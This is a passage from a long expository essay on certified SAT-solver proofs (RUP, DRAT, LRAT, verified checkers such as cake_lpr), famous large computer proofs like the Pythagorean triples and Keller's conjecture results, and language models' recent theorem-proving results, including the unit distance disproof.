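That check is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP, because it starts from the opposite of the new clause. A solver can easily log a RUP proof because it only has to print the clauses it learns anyway. The checker has more work to do because it must find which clauses have one part left. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) note in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* that checking a single line of a proof may require thousands of such steps.

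The list of clauses also keeps growing. Solvers discard clauses they no longer need, so later formats let them record these deletions. In our example, once the checker has accepted "not x1", it can delete clauses 2, 6 and 8, which all contain "not x1" and so can no longer fail. The checker doesn't need to verify deletions, because removing a requirement never makes a solvable problem unsolvable.

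Another limitation of RUP is that it accepts only clauses that follow from the earlier ones, and some solvers add clauses that don't. For example, the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y" both hold when x is false and y is true, so "x" does not follow from them. But adding "x" is harmless, because any solution with x false is still a solution after x is changed to true. The only clause this change could break is "not x or y". To rule that out, the checker joins y, the other part of that clause, to the new clause "x" and tests the result, "x or y", by RUP. The test succeeds, so y must be true whenever x is false, and "not x or y" still holds after the change.

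This is the idea behind RAT, short for resolution asymmetric tautology. The checker picks one part of the new clause and finds every existing clause that contains its opposite. It joins the rest of each such clause to the new one and tests each result by RUP. If all of them pass, adding the new clause may remove some solutions but never all of them.

DRAT combines RAT with clause deletion. Its design goals include making proofs easy for solvers to write and covering every technique in the leading solvers (Heule 2016, *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*). Meeting these goals makes checking slower, because the checker still has to search for the clauses it needs and may have to run many tests for a single line. The files can also be very large, although a binary version cuts their size to about a third.

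Much of a DRAT file is unnecessary, because solvers learn many clauses they never use. The checker DRAT-trim removes these by working backwards. It marks the empty clause, finds the earlier clauses needed to confirm it, marks those, and does the same for each marked clause as it moves towards the start. *Trimming Graphs Using Clausal Proof Optimization* (2019) explains that the marked lines form a shorter proof, and that the marked clauses from the original problem are together contradictory without the rest. If we had included 1 + 2 = 3 in our example, trimming would have removed it. The other ten clauses would all have stayed, since each line of the certificate uses five of them.

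LRAT, which Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced, removes the searching. It gives every clause a number and lists the clauses that the checker should use, in order. Our certificate looks like this in the two formats:

```
DRAT      LRAT
-1 0      11 -1 0 2 3 6 8 9 0
0         12 0 11 1 4 5 7 10 0
```

A minus sign means "not" and 0 ends a list. The first LRAT line adds clause 11, "not x1", and lists clauses 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9 for the checker to go through. The second line adds the empty clause. At each step the checker only has to confirm that the next listed clause has one part left, or none if it is the last.

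The extra numbers make the file longer, and a program has to compute them. In 2016 Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that doing this in the solver would slow it down considerably, so DRAT-trim added the numbers afterwards. The solver CaDiCaL now writes LRAT directly, so this separate step is no longer necessary. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking the resulting file can take less time than solving the problem.

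### Can we trust the checker?

Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, ask why anyone should trust a checker if they don't trust a solver. One reason is that checkers are short enough for people to read carefully, though programmers still make mistakes in short programs. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found errors in three widely used checkers. One of them, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause with no supporting clauses. It would therefore confirm that "x or y" and "not x or y" have no solution, although setting y to true satisfies both. DRAT-trim misread numbers that began with a zero, and so accepted a false proof too.

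It is better to prove in a proof assistant that the checker never accepts a false certificate. LRAT made this practical because an LRAT checker doesn't have to search, which makes it much easier to reason about. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote one verified checker in Coq and another in ACL2. DRAT-trim could then prepare proofs for these checkers without anyone having to trust it.

Even then, other programs had to turn the verified method into something a computer could run. Tan and colleagues identify three places where errors could enter: the translation into a programming language, the code that reads files and prints results, and the compiler. Their checker, cake_lpr, has proofs that cover all three and extend to its machine code. If it prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the input file describes a list of clauses with no solution. Readers still have to trust the proof assistant, the assumptions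 about how the computer behaves, and the hardware, but not the solver or the certificate.

The SAT Competition used cake_lpr in 2020, and its current rules, in *Output Format*, offer a choice of cake_lpr, GRAT and VeriPB. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes another verified checker, which can run while the solver is still working. Philipp had AI agents write two more, and no person reviewed their code or proofs. The two checkers agreed on 14,555 test cases and rejected all of the roughly 3,200 bad proofs among them.

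Reliable checking also lets people experiment more freely with solvers. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), a language model rewrote parts of a solver, and the researchers discarded any version that produced a proof that DRAT-trim rejected. They had to trust DRAT-trim, but they didn't have to show that the model's code was correct in general.

### Splitting a hard problem into cubes

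Hard problems need several stages before and after the solver runs. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, describe five: encode the problem as clauses, transform the clauses, split the problem into cases, solve each case, and validate the results. Their problem was like ours, but with a² + b² = c² in place of a + b = c and numbers up to 7,825. They could encode it the same way, with two clauses for each triple. One variable per number is not enough for more than two colours, so *Schur Number Five* (2017), which treats our problem with five colours, uses a variable for each combination of a number and a colour, and extra clauses to give every number at least one colour.

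The transformation stage often includes symmetry breaking, which avoids solving the same case twice. In our example, swapping red and blue in any solution gives another solution, so we can assume that 1 is red by adding the clause "x1". This halves the work but is awkward to certify. For the numbers 1 to 4, "x1" removes one of the two solutions, so the clause fails the RUP check. It also fails the RAT check, which allows only one variable to change, because here all four numbers have to change colour. Heule and colleagues managed to express this kind of step in DRAT, but called it "tricky".

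Newer proof formats make symmetry breaking easier. In *Verified Substitution Redundancy Checking*, Codel, Avigad and Heule (2024) let a line of a proof specify how to exchange variables, and wrote a checker that they verified in Lean. They illustrate the format with the theorem that among any 18 people, there are four who all know each other or four who are all strangers. A resolution proof takes around a billion steps, while theirs adds only 38 clauses. They built it by hand because no solver could yet produce such proofs.

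VeriPB works with inequalities instead. If true is 1 and false is 0, "x or not y" becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1. This helps with counting. To show that ten pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only nine, we can add up the inequalities for the pigeons and compare the total with the number of holes. A resolution proof of the same fact grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. In *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026*, Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) see no reason to use VeriPB for a solver whose reasoning is easy to express in DRAT, but recommend it for symmetry breaking and counting. VeriPB fills in the details of a proof, and a verified program, CakePB, checks the result.

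In cube-and-conquer, a program then divides the transformed problem into cases called cubes, each of which fixes the values of some variables. Our example has two cubes, "x1" and "not x1". Heule and colleagues used a million cubes. One program chose them by trying out variables and measuring how much each simplified the problem, and an ordinary solver then worked on each cube. On average, each cube took 79 seconds of further splitting, 48 seconds of solving and 61 seconds of checking.

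Each cube has its own proof, which is valid only under that cube's assumptions. To combine the proofs, the solver adds the negation of each cube's assumptions to every line of that cube's proof. For the cube "x1", it adds "or not x1" to every line. The last line then changes from the empty clause to "not x1", which is the first line of our original certificate.

The million proofs came to almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues checked them all but published only the cubes, in a 68-gigabyte archive. Others could use the cubes to regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 processor-hours and check them in about 16,000. In *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, Szeider (2026) reports that the link to the archive was dead by August 2026. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) describes checking each LRAT proof, deleting it and publishing only a hash, a short fingerprint of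 the file. A hash can show that two people have the same file, but nobody can check a proof from it. A sceptic may therefore have to repeat much of the search, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Do the cubes cover every case?

A million correct proofs are worthless if the cubes leave out a case. Suppose we split our problem into three cubes:

- x1
- not x1 and x2
- not x1 and not x2

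To check that the cubes cover every case, we write the opposite of each cube as a clause: "not x1", "x1 or not x2" and "x1 or x2". A setting that satisfied all three clauses would lie outside every cube. A solver can show that no such setting exists and write a certificate, which we check like any other. If we had forgotten the third cube, we would have only the first two clauses, and the solver would find a solution with x1 and x2 both false, which is the case we forgot.

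Heule and colleagues call this certificate the "tautology proof" and put it at the end of the combined proof. People may also check the cubes separately on many computers, but then someone has to make sure that all the results belong to the same problem and none are missing. Tan and colleagues extended cake_lpr's correctness proof to cover this case, so readers need not rely on an informal argument for combining the results.

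### Do the clauses express the theorem?

A checker that accepts our certificate confirms that the ten clauses have no solution. It doesn't check whether those clauses correctly express the problem about colours and sums. Suppose we had meant to forbid only sums of two different numbers, but included clauses for 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 by mistake. The certificate would still be valid, but the theorem we meant to prove would be false, because we could colour 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue.

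A program can make a similar mistake when it reads a problem. Philipp found that one solver, Sundance, ignored commands that cancelled earlier assumptions. It could then produce a valid proof about the wrong problem, which a verified checker accepted. His remedy is for the checker to read the original problem itself instead of relying on the solver's version.

The simplest safeguard against errors in the encoding is to keep it short. Heule and colleagues wrote theirs in 19 lines of C, which a reader can compare with the problem in a few minutes. More complicated problems need further safeguards. For *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026), about voting rules that give nobody a reason to misreport their preferences, the researchers published the program that wrote the clauses, extracted a proof that people could read, and formalised the result in Isabelle. The readable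 proof covers only one small case, but it runs to more than 20 pages and applies the main assumption more than 3,000 times, so readers can sample the reasoning but few will check it all.

The most thorough way to check an encoding is to write it in a proof assistant and formally prove that the theorem is true if the clauses have no solution. This proof fails if the encoding is wrong. Szeider uses this method in Lean, with a tool that also turns the LRAT certificate into a Lean theorem. The tool combines the results for the cubes with the certificate that they cover every case. It can read a certificate while the solver is writing it, and in one experiment it processed 174 terabytes without storing any of it.

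Szeider's method is slower than a specialised checker. On one certificate it needed about 15 times as much processor time as Lammich's checker. The method also relies on Lean's compiler, because running every step through the kernel would take too much memory. Lean lists this reliance among the theorem's assumptions, where readers can see it.

A proof assistant can connect the clauses of an encoding to a formal theorem, though someone must still check that the theorem's statement matches the intended claim. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) is therefore too pessimistic about the clauses when it calls the correctness of an encoding "impossible to formally guarantee".

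## The large SAT proofs and how they were received, 2014 to 2024

In 2014 Konev and Lisitsa, two computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, used SAT solvers to settle one case of a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in the 1930s. *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture* reported a 13-gigabyte certificate. By November 2017 the largest certificate was two petabytes, about 150,000 times as large. Critics of these proofs mostly questioned their value, and seldom their correctness. People had been much less sure of a 1988 result, in which a search program found no projective plane of order 10 and produced no certificate.

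### The Erdős discrepancy problem

Given an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, we can pick a step size, such as 3, and add up the 3rd, 6th and 9th terms and so on, stopping anywhere. Erdős conjectured that for every such sequence and any limit we set, some step size and stopping point will give a total farther from zero than that limit.

We can prove this by hand for a limit of 1. The total of an even number of terms is even, so it has to be 0. For every step size, the first and second terms must therefore have opposite signs, as must the third and fourth, and so on. Suppose that term 1 is +1. Doubling a position reverses the sign, so terms 2, 4 and 8 are −1, +1 and −1. Term 3 is the opposite of term 4, so it is −1, which makes term 6 equal to +1 and term 12 equal to −1. Term 5 is the opposite of term 6, so it is −1 and term 10 is +1. Term 9 is the opposite of term 10, so it is −1. But terms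 9 and 12 are the third and fourth in steps of 3, so they should have opposite signs, and both are −1. Therefore no sequence of 12 terms can stay within the limit.

Nobody knew the answer for a limit of 2. Members of Polymath, an open online collaboration among mathematicians, had written a program that found a sequence of 1,124 terms. They thought it unlikely that a computer could settle the question "just by a clever search of all possibilities".

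Konev and Lisitsa produced their proof on desktop computers. One solver took about 13 minutes to find a suitable sequence of 1,160 terms, then reported that none had 1,161. A second solver, Glucose, confirmed this and wrote the certificate in about six hours, and a checker took about as long to verify it. Konev and Lisitsa compared the certificate's size to that of the whole of Wikipedia, and acknowledged that people might doubt how far it could count as a proof. They also looked for something a mathematician could use. They found that the certificate needed only step sizes up to 358, although they had allowed up to 387, but they could not say whether this would help anyone find a human proof.

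A limit of 3 was much harder. Konev and Lisitsa found a sequence of 13,000 terms, and *On the Erdos Discrepancy Problem* (2014) later raised the lower bound to 127,646. In 2015 Terence Tao proved the conjecture for every limit. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), he built on results from the Polymath project.

### Pythagorean triples

In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer to another colouring question. Can we colour every positive whole number red or blue so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a² + b² = c²? The best colouring anyone had found covered the numbers up to 7,664. After solving similar problems with longer sums of squares, some researchers had conjectured that such a colouring of all the numbers exists.

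In May 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, and that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The computation took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processors of the Stampede supercomputer in Texas. Their certificate was almost 200 terabytes, about 15,000 times as large as Konev and Lisitsa's 2014 certificate for the Erdős discrepancy problem.

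The original checker was not formally verified, so other researchers regenerated the proof and checked it with one that was. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that solving the problem again took 508 processor-days and the verified checker took 2,608. The details this checker needed increased the certificate to 389 terabytes. The result still depends on Heule's 19-line encoding program being correct.

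### Schur number five, Keller's conjecture and empty hexagons

Heule next solved the problem about a + b = c for five colours. *Schur Number Five* shows that a colouring exists for the numbers up to 160 but not up to 161. Geoffrey Exoo had found a colouring for 160 in 1994, so Heule had to rule out 161. The computation took more than 14 processor-years and produced the two-petabyte certificate. A checker that had been verified in the proof assistant ACL2 took another 36 processor-years to confirm it. There are 120 ways to rearrange five colours, and Heule added clauses to avoid searching all of them. These clauses were easier to get wrong than the basic encoding, so he also produced a proof that adding them could not make a solvable problem unsolvable.

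The resolution of Keller's conjecture relied more on human arguments. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1930 that if identical cubes, all facing the same way, fill a space without gaps or overlaps, then two of them share a complete face. By 2002 mathematicians had shown that this is true in up to six dimensions and false in eight or more, which left only dimension seven open.

Earlier mathematicians had turned the conjecture into a question about graphs. In the plane, we label each position of a square with two digits from 0 to 3, which give its coordinates in half-sides and repeat every two sides. We join two labels if they meet both of two conditions. Their digits must differ by exactly 2 in at least one place, so that the squares do not overlap, and must differ in both places, so that the squares do not share a whole edge. A counterexample would need four labels, each joined to the other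 three. We can assume that one is 00. Another must start with 2 or 3 and end with 0 or 1, and only 21 is joined to 00. A third must start with 0 or 1 and end with 2 or 3, which leaves only 12. But 21 and 12 differ by 1 in each place, so they are not joined, and there is no counterexample of this kind.

In seven dimensions the labels have seven digits, and a counterexample needs 128 of them. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* that three such graphs contain no suitable set. The formula for the smallest had 39,424 variables and 200,320 clauses. Solving it with general-purpose symmetry breaking took a few processor-years, so they used arguments specific to the problem to reduce the time. Some of these were hard to write as clauses. One relied on the theorem that Keller's conjecture is true in six dimensions.

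A formally verified checker confirmed the certificates, but people still had to referee the argument that led to them. Ruling out the smallest graph was enough for readers who accepted a reduction that Andrzej Kisielewicz had published in 2017. Brakensiek and colleagues also ruled out the two larger ones so that readers could rely instead on older work, which in one case was much simpler.

In 2006 Tobias Gerken and Carlos Nicolás independently proved the empty hexagon theorem, which says that any large enough set of points in a plane, with no three on a line, contains six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Heule and Scheucher (2024) showed in *Happy Ending* that the exact number needed is 30. The points can be arranged in infinitely many ways, but the proof uses only whether going from the first to the second to the third point of each triple means turning left or right.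 Thirty points give 4,060 triples. The solver took 17,300 processor-hours to show that no combination of turns avoids an empty hexagon.

This translation from geometry to clauses is harder to check by eye than Heule's 19 lines. In *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024), Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and Gallicchio therefore formalised both the geometry and the encoding in Lean. They expected their definitions to be useful for similar problems about points.

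### The projective plane of order 10

The best evidence of what certificates add comes from a problem that people had already solved twice without them. A projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two lines meet in exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. In the card game Dobble, the cards correspond to lines and the symbols to points, so any two cards share exactly one symbol. In a plane of order n, each line has n + 1 points. Mathematicians can build a plane whenever n is a prime or a power of a prime, and they know of no planes of any other order. A theorem from 1949 rules out a plane of order 6 but not one of order 10, which would have 111 points and 111 lines.

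We can describe such a plane by a table with a row for each line and a column for each point, writing 1 if the point is on the line and 0 if not. Now add rows together in every possible combination, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Write w₁₅ for the number of different results that contain exactly fifteen 1s, and so on. Edward Assmus and Harold Mattson proved that any plane of order 10 would satisfy

w₁₉ = 141w₁₂ − 27w₁₅ + 7w₁₆ + 24,675.

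A computer search in 1973 showed that w₁₅ is 0. None of the other terms can be negative, so at least 24,675 results must have nineteen 1s. A program can start rebuilding the table from any of them. Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz reduced the hardest type to about 640,000 essentially different starting arrangements and tried to complete every one. This took the equivalent of about two years on a VAX and three months on a Cray supercomputer.

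The main run finished on 11 November 1988, and the news spread immediately. A week later the team learned that the program had been unable to handle one arrangement. They dealt with it by 29 November. In December the *New York Times* ran the headline "Is a Math Proof a Proof If No One Can Check It?" (recorded by Walsh in *prob025*). The team then found another unfinished arrangement, which took them until the end of January 1989.

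Lam was among the most candid critics of the result. In *Is This Really the End* he called it "only an experimental result" and asked for an independent check or, better, a theoretical explanation. The Cray was known to change bits in its memory at random about once every thousand hours, so he expected two or three such errors in the search. His colleagues had found one by chance when they repeated some work after a breakdown. Such an error could make the program skip a solution without anyone noticing.

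Lam argued that random hardware errors were very unlikely to have changed the answer. If a plane existed, it would contain 24,675 of the patterns, and the program could have found it from any of them. Even if all of these led to the same starting arrangement, three random errors among 640,000 arrangements would have less than one chance in 100,000 of affecting that one. The argument is good for hardware errors, but it doesn't cover programming mistakes, which Lam knew from experience were easy to make and which can affect every relevant case in the same way.

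Dominique Roy repeated the search in 2011 with new programs and again found no plane. In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (2020), Bright, Cheung and colleagues translated the hardest part into clauses and split it into 312 million cubes, which took about 15,000 processor-hours to solve. The certificates came to about 110 tebibytes and took about 33,000 hours to check. The team had already certified two smaller parts, one of which needed about a terabyte, according to *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020).

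The new search also found no plane, but its number of starting arrangements disagreed with both earlier searches, which also disagreed with each other. Lam's team had reported 639,624, while Bright and colleagues found 639,075. The net difference is only 549 because larger differences in individual cases partly cancel out. In seven of the 45 cases Lam's count was too high, which may only mean that his team did some work twice. In another case his team had counted 5,958 arrangements when there were 8,040. If the program searched only the reported number, it missed more than 2,000 arrangements that could have led to a plane. Nobody can check this now, because the old code and data are gone.

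The 2011 search had a different fault. In the August 2026 talk *Can We Trust the Machine*, Bright (2026) showed a 51-column partial plane that the SAT solver had found, although Roy's search had supposedly proved that no such partial plane existed. The two independent searches had reached the right conclusion, but both contained errors that their agreement had not revealed. Repeating a computation, which was the best evidence available for the four colour theorem's reducibility tests, was therefore weaker evidence here than it had seemed.

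The new proof is not completely formal either. It depends on theoretical results from the 1970s and on scripts that no one has verified, and in his talk Bright still listed the encodings among the things people had to trust. The idea of a certificate was also not clear to everyone. Ludwig (2023), who was preparing a talk about Dobble for school students, asked about the paper on a Lean forum, noting that it "certifies" the earlier work and adding, "I don't understand what this means".

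### "Is it really maths?"

Journalists liked the Pythagorean triples proof for its size. A *Nature* story, which UT Austin reposted as *Marijn Heule Uses Texas' Stampede Supercomputer to Crack 200-Terabyte Math Proof* (2016), compared the proof's size to that of all the digitised text in the US Library of Congress. CNRS News' *The Longest Proof in the History of Mathematics* (2016) estimated that a person would need 10 billion years to read it. Graham called 200 terabytes "unbelievable", but he accepted the proof and paid the $100.

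In 1988 the *New York Times* asked whether an uncheckable proof was a proof at all. *Nature*'s headline asked whether the Pythagorean triples proof was "really maths", which is a question about understanding. Kullmann told *Nature* that the solution gave no underlying reason why the colouring was impossible, and Heule and colleagues had described SAT solver proofs as "a giant heap of random information" to a human reader. Ian Stewart made the same complaint about the four colour theorem. Thurston's explanation of that controversy fits the Pythagorean triples proof better than it fits the four colour proof, because there was so little doubt that the newer proof was correct.

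*How Hard, Really, is SAT* (2016), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, focused more on what the proof meant for computer science. Theorists generally assume that the worst SAT problems take exponentially long to solve, and some computer security depends on certain problems being hard. The post discussed how to interpret the solvers' success on such a large problem.

Heule and Kullmann (2017) answered the critics in *The Science of Brute Force*. They argued that some short statements may have only very long proofs, and that ignoring these would leave "random holes in our knowledge". They called such statements "alien". They called the four colour theorem "weakly human", because people had designed and could understand its list of cases, even though a machine checked them. They also pointed out that engineers use the same methods to show that a chip or a railway system has no dangerous fault,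 and that a trustworthy answer matters more than an explanation in such work.

The engineering argument is a good reason to develop SAT solvers, but it doesn't make the Pythagorean triples proof any more enlightening. Heule and Kullmann's first argument is more relevant, but nobody has shown that the theorem lacks a short proof. They said only that it might lack one, and they considered proving that kind of result an important problem in its own right. They also suggested that people could learn from huge proofs by studying which clauses the proofs use, but conceded that this gives limited insight into colouring problems, where proofs tend to use a large share of the clauses.

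The solver did give a partial reason why 7,825 is the first number to fail. Heule and colleagues fixed the colour of one number and found that 2,304 others then have the same colour in every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always one colour, and 625 and 7,800 are always the other. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so 7,825 cannot be either colour. Anyone can follow this, and it is more of an explanation than critics of the proof might expect. But it only moves the mystery to the four smaller numbers, and the reason their colours are forced is still buried in the computation.

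Tao's proof of the Erdős conjecture applies to every limit, while the SAT certificate covers only a limit of 2. *Nature* called Tao's proof "much more satisfying". The SAT result is still needed to show that the longest sequence for a limit of 2 has 1,160 terms, which Tao's proof does not establish. SAT solvers also found the exact values for Schur number five and the empty hexagon theorem, but in those cases the human proofs that a maximum exists came first, in 1917 and 2006. In all three cases readers can understand why there must be a maximum, and it seems reasonable to let a computer find it.

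The complaint is strongest for Pythagorean triples. When Heule and Kullmann wrote in 2017, the certificate was the only known proof even of the general statement that two colours must eventually fail. But the computer result also changed expectations most in this case. Some researchers had believed that two colours would always suffice, and anyone looking for a human proof now knew which answer to aim for. With three colours, even knowing the answer may be out of reach, since Heule and Kullmann found colourings for the numbers up to 10 million and had no idea where such colourings would stop.

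### Who was credited

The papers listed the people who set up the problems as authors. None listed a solver, although Zeilberger had listed his computer as an author. Konev and Lisitsa named the two solvers they used and cited the solvers' developers, but did not make them coauthors. *On the Erdos Discrepancy Problem*, however, describes a proof of unsatisfiability as "generated by Lingeling", one of those solvers.

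Sources differed on whom to credit for the Pythagorean triples proof. *Nature*'s headline credited "a computer". The University of Texas named Heule in its headline, while the University of Kentucky announced that "Professor Victor Marek and collaborators" had solved the problem. Graham gave his cheque to Heule. The paper supports that choice, since it states that Heule developed the framework and its search methods and did all the programming and experiments.

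Heule and Kullmann wrote that the proof was constructed "completely automatically". That is true of the final run, but Heule and his coauthors had first hand-tuned the constants that controlled how the problem was split. They estimated that the computation would have taken about 300,000 processor-hours with the standard settings, instead of 35,000.

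## Language models begin to prove theorems, 2024 to August 2026

Language models accept problems in ordinary mathematical prose, whereas SAT solvers need them translated into clauses. The models can therefore attempt almost any problem, though for years most of their proofs looked plausible but were invalid. Between July 2024 and August 2026, many mathematicians came to take these proofs seriously, largely because experts or proof assistants had checked a few of the results.

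### From the Olympiad to Erdős's problems

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People translated the six problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. It solved three problems, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and Joseph Myers marked the answers and awarded 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some answers took as long as three days, while students have nine hours for all six problems. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems within the time limit. They wrote their answers in ordinary prose, and people marked them by reading them.

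Olympiad problems have known answers, so to test models on open problems, AI companies turned to a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began the list in early 2023 for his own use and put it on a website he expected nobody else to visit, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems, but it had only found published papers that already solved them. Bloom, who listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) recounts that rivals mocked OpenAI and Weil deleted his post.

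For the First Proof experiment of February 2026, mathematicians chose ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, but whose answers had never appeared online. They published the questions, let anyone try to solve them with AI, and released the answers a week later. Models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), though "with varying levels of autonomy", so it was hard to tell how much people had helped.

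*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes a second round with stricter rules. Each of four systems had one attempt at each of ten new questions, with no further contact with the organisers. The organisers later published the answers, costs, logs and referees' reports.

Gowers changed his assessment that spring. He wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that people could at first laugh off the solutions to Erdős problems because many were already in the literature. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had now produced what he considered PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him.

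### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance on the grid and then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. For example, before the shrinking, a point far from the edge has only 4 others at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4² and we can swap the two numbers or change their signs.

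The number 65 works so well because its prime factors split when we allow numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. We have 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which correspond to the two sums of squares. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of partners, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid needs more points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. If he was right, then for any exponent c above 1, such as 1.01, all large enough arrangements of n points would have fewer than n^c pairs.

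The model found arrangements that beat n raised to some fixed exponent above 1, however large n becomes. Erdős had used more and more primes in one number system. The new proof uses a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems, where each prime splits into more and more pairs.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version that needs only the prime 101. Among the numbers a + bi, 101 splits into one pair, (10 + i)(10 − i). In the larger systems it splits into f pairs, where f can be as large as we like, so the number of ways to choose from the pairs grows exponentially with f. A choice may not correspond to a number in the system, but the choices fall into a limited number of classes. Comparing two choices from the same class produces a number of size exactly 1, which is used as a step from one point to another.

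The number of points also grows exponentially with f, so the proof has to show that the number of pairs grows faster. If there were at most 100^f points and at least 110^f pairs, for example, there would be at least n^1.02 pairs for every f. The real margin is much smaller. In the version with 101, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the paper's nine authors, later raised the exponent to 1.014114, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

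The proof also needs an endless supply of suitable number systems. The supply is endless exactly when a certain group, a collection of symmetries, is infinite. Alon and colleagues show that the group is infinite using a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964. Under this theorem, the group must be infinite if the number of relations between its generators is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators. This group has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, and 5²/4 is 6.25.

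### Who checked it, and what they added

Before the announcement, two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved, to check the proof. He soon decided that it was correct. Other mathematicians also had early access, and the companion paper, which has nine authors, gives a complete proof in a few pages. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thought that fewer people would have been willing to check the details of a longer argument.

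Mathematicians also simplified the model's proof. The model had used many primes and carefully balanced their number against the growth of the number systems, but Sawin saw that one prime was enough. People had already used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the exposition of the first version that outsiders read.

Noga Alon, who had often heard Erdős lecture on the problem, believed that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Most expected the conjecture to be true. Gowers had worked on it a little and never considered trying to disprove it. Sawin identified a more technical obstacle, which is that the natural construction in any one number system gives the same growth as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number systems, but had kept their degree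 bounded because letting it grow was "a very scary dynamic".

Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. But he had first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. He expected a proof to need a major new idea, but could imagine a program finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

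Melanie Matchett Wood thought the same experts could have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did studying the model's proof. Nobody can test this, and she acknowledged that they would have had no particular reason to look. She also pointed out that the announcement did not show how often AI's claimed proofs had been wrong.

Wood also complained about credit, because the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. Readers would assume that a human author who left out such references did not know the work, but a language model has in some sense already seen it. Wang noted that the model's recorded reasoning probably drew on papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, and asked whether they had expected an AI company to derive headline results from their work.

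Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent advocate of Lean, knew many of the mathematicians who vouched for the proof. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), he wrote that he trusted "a few" of them and that his first question was whether anyone had formalised the proof. Nobody had, but two Lean versions followed, of 14,831 and about 33,000 lines. Both assume the same two older results without proof, according to *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes the shorter version. That version's developers compared the statements of those results with the published sources by hand. Lean checks the new argument, but readers still rely on ordinary refereeing for the older theorems.

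### The Jacobian conjecture

The summer's best-known result was much easier to check. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem.

The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is not zero, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map. Alpöge's example turns x, y and z into three numbers:

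- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

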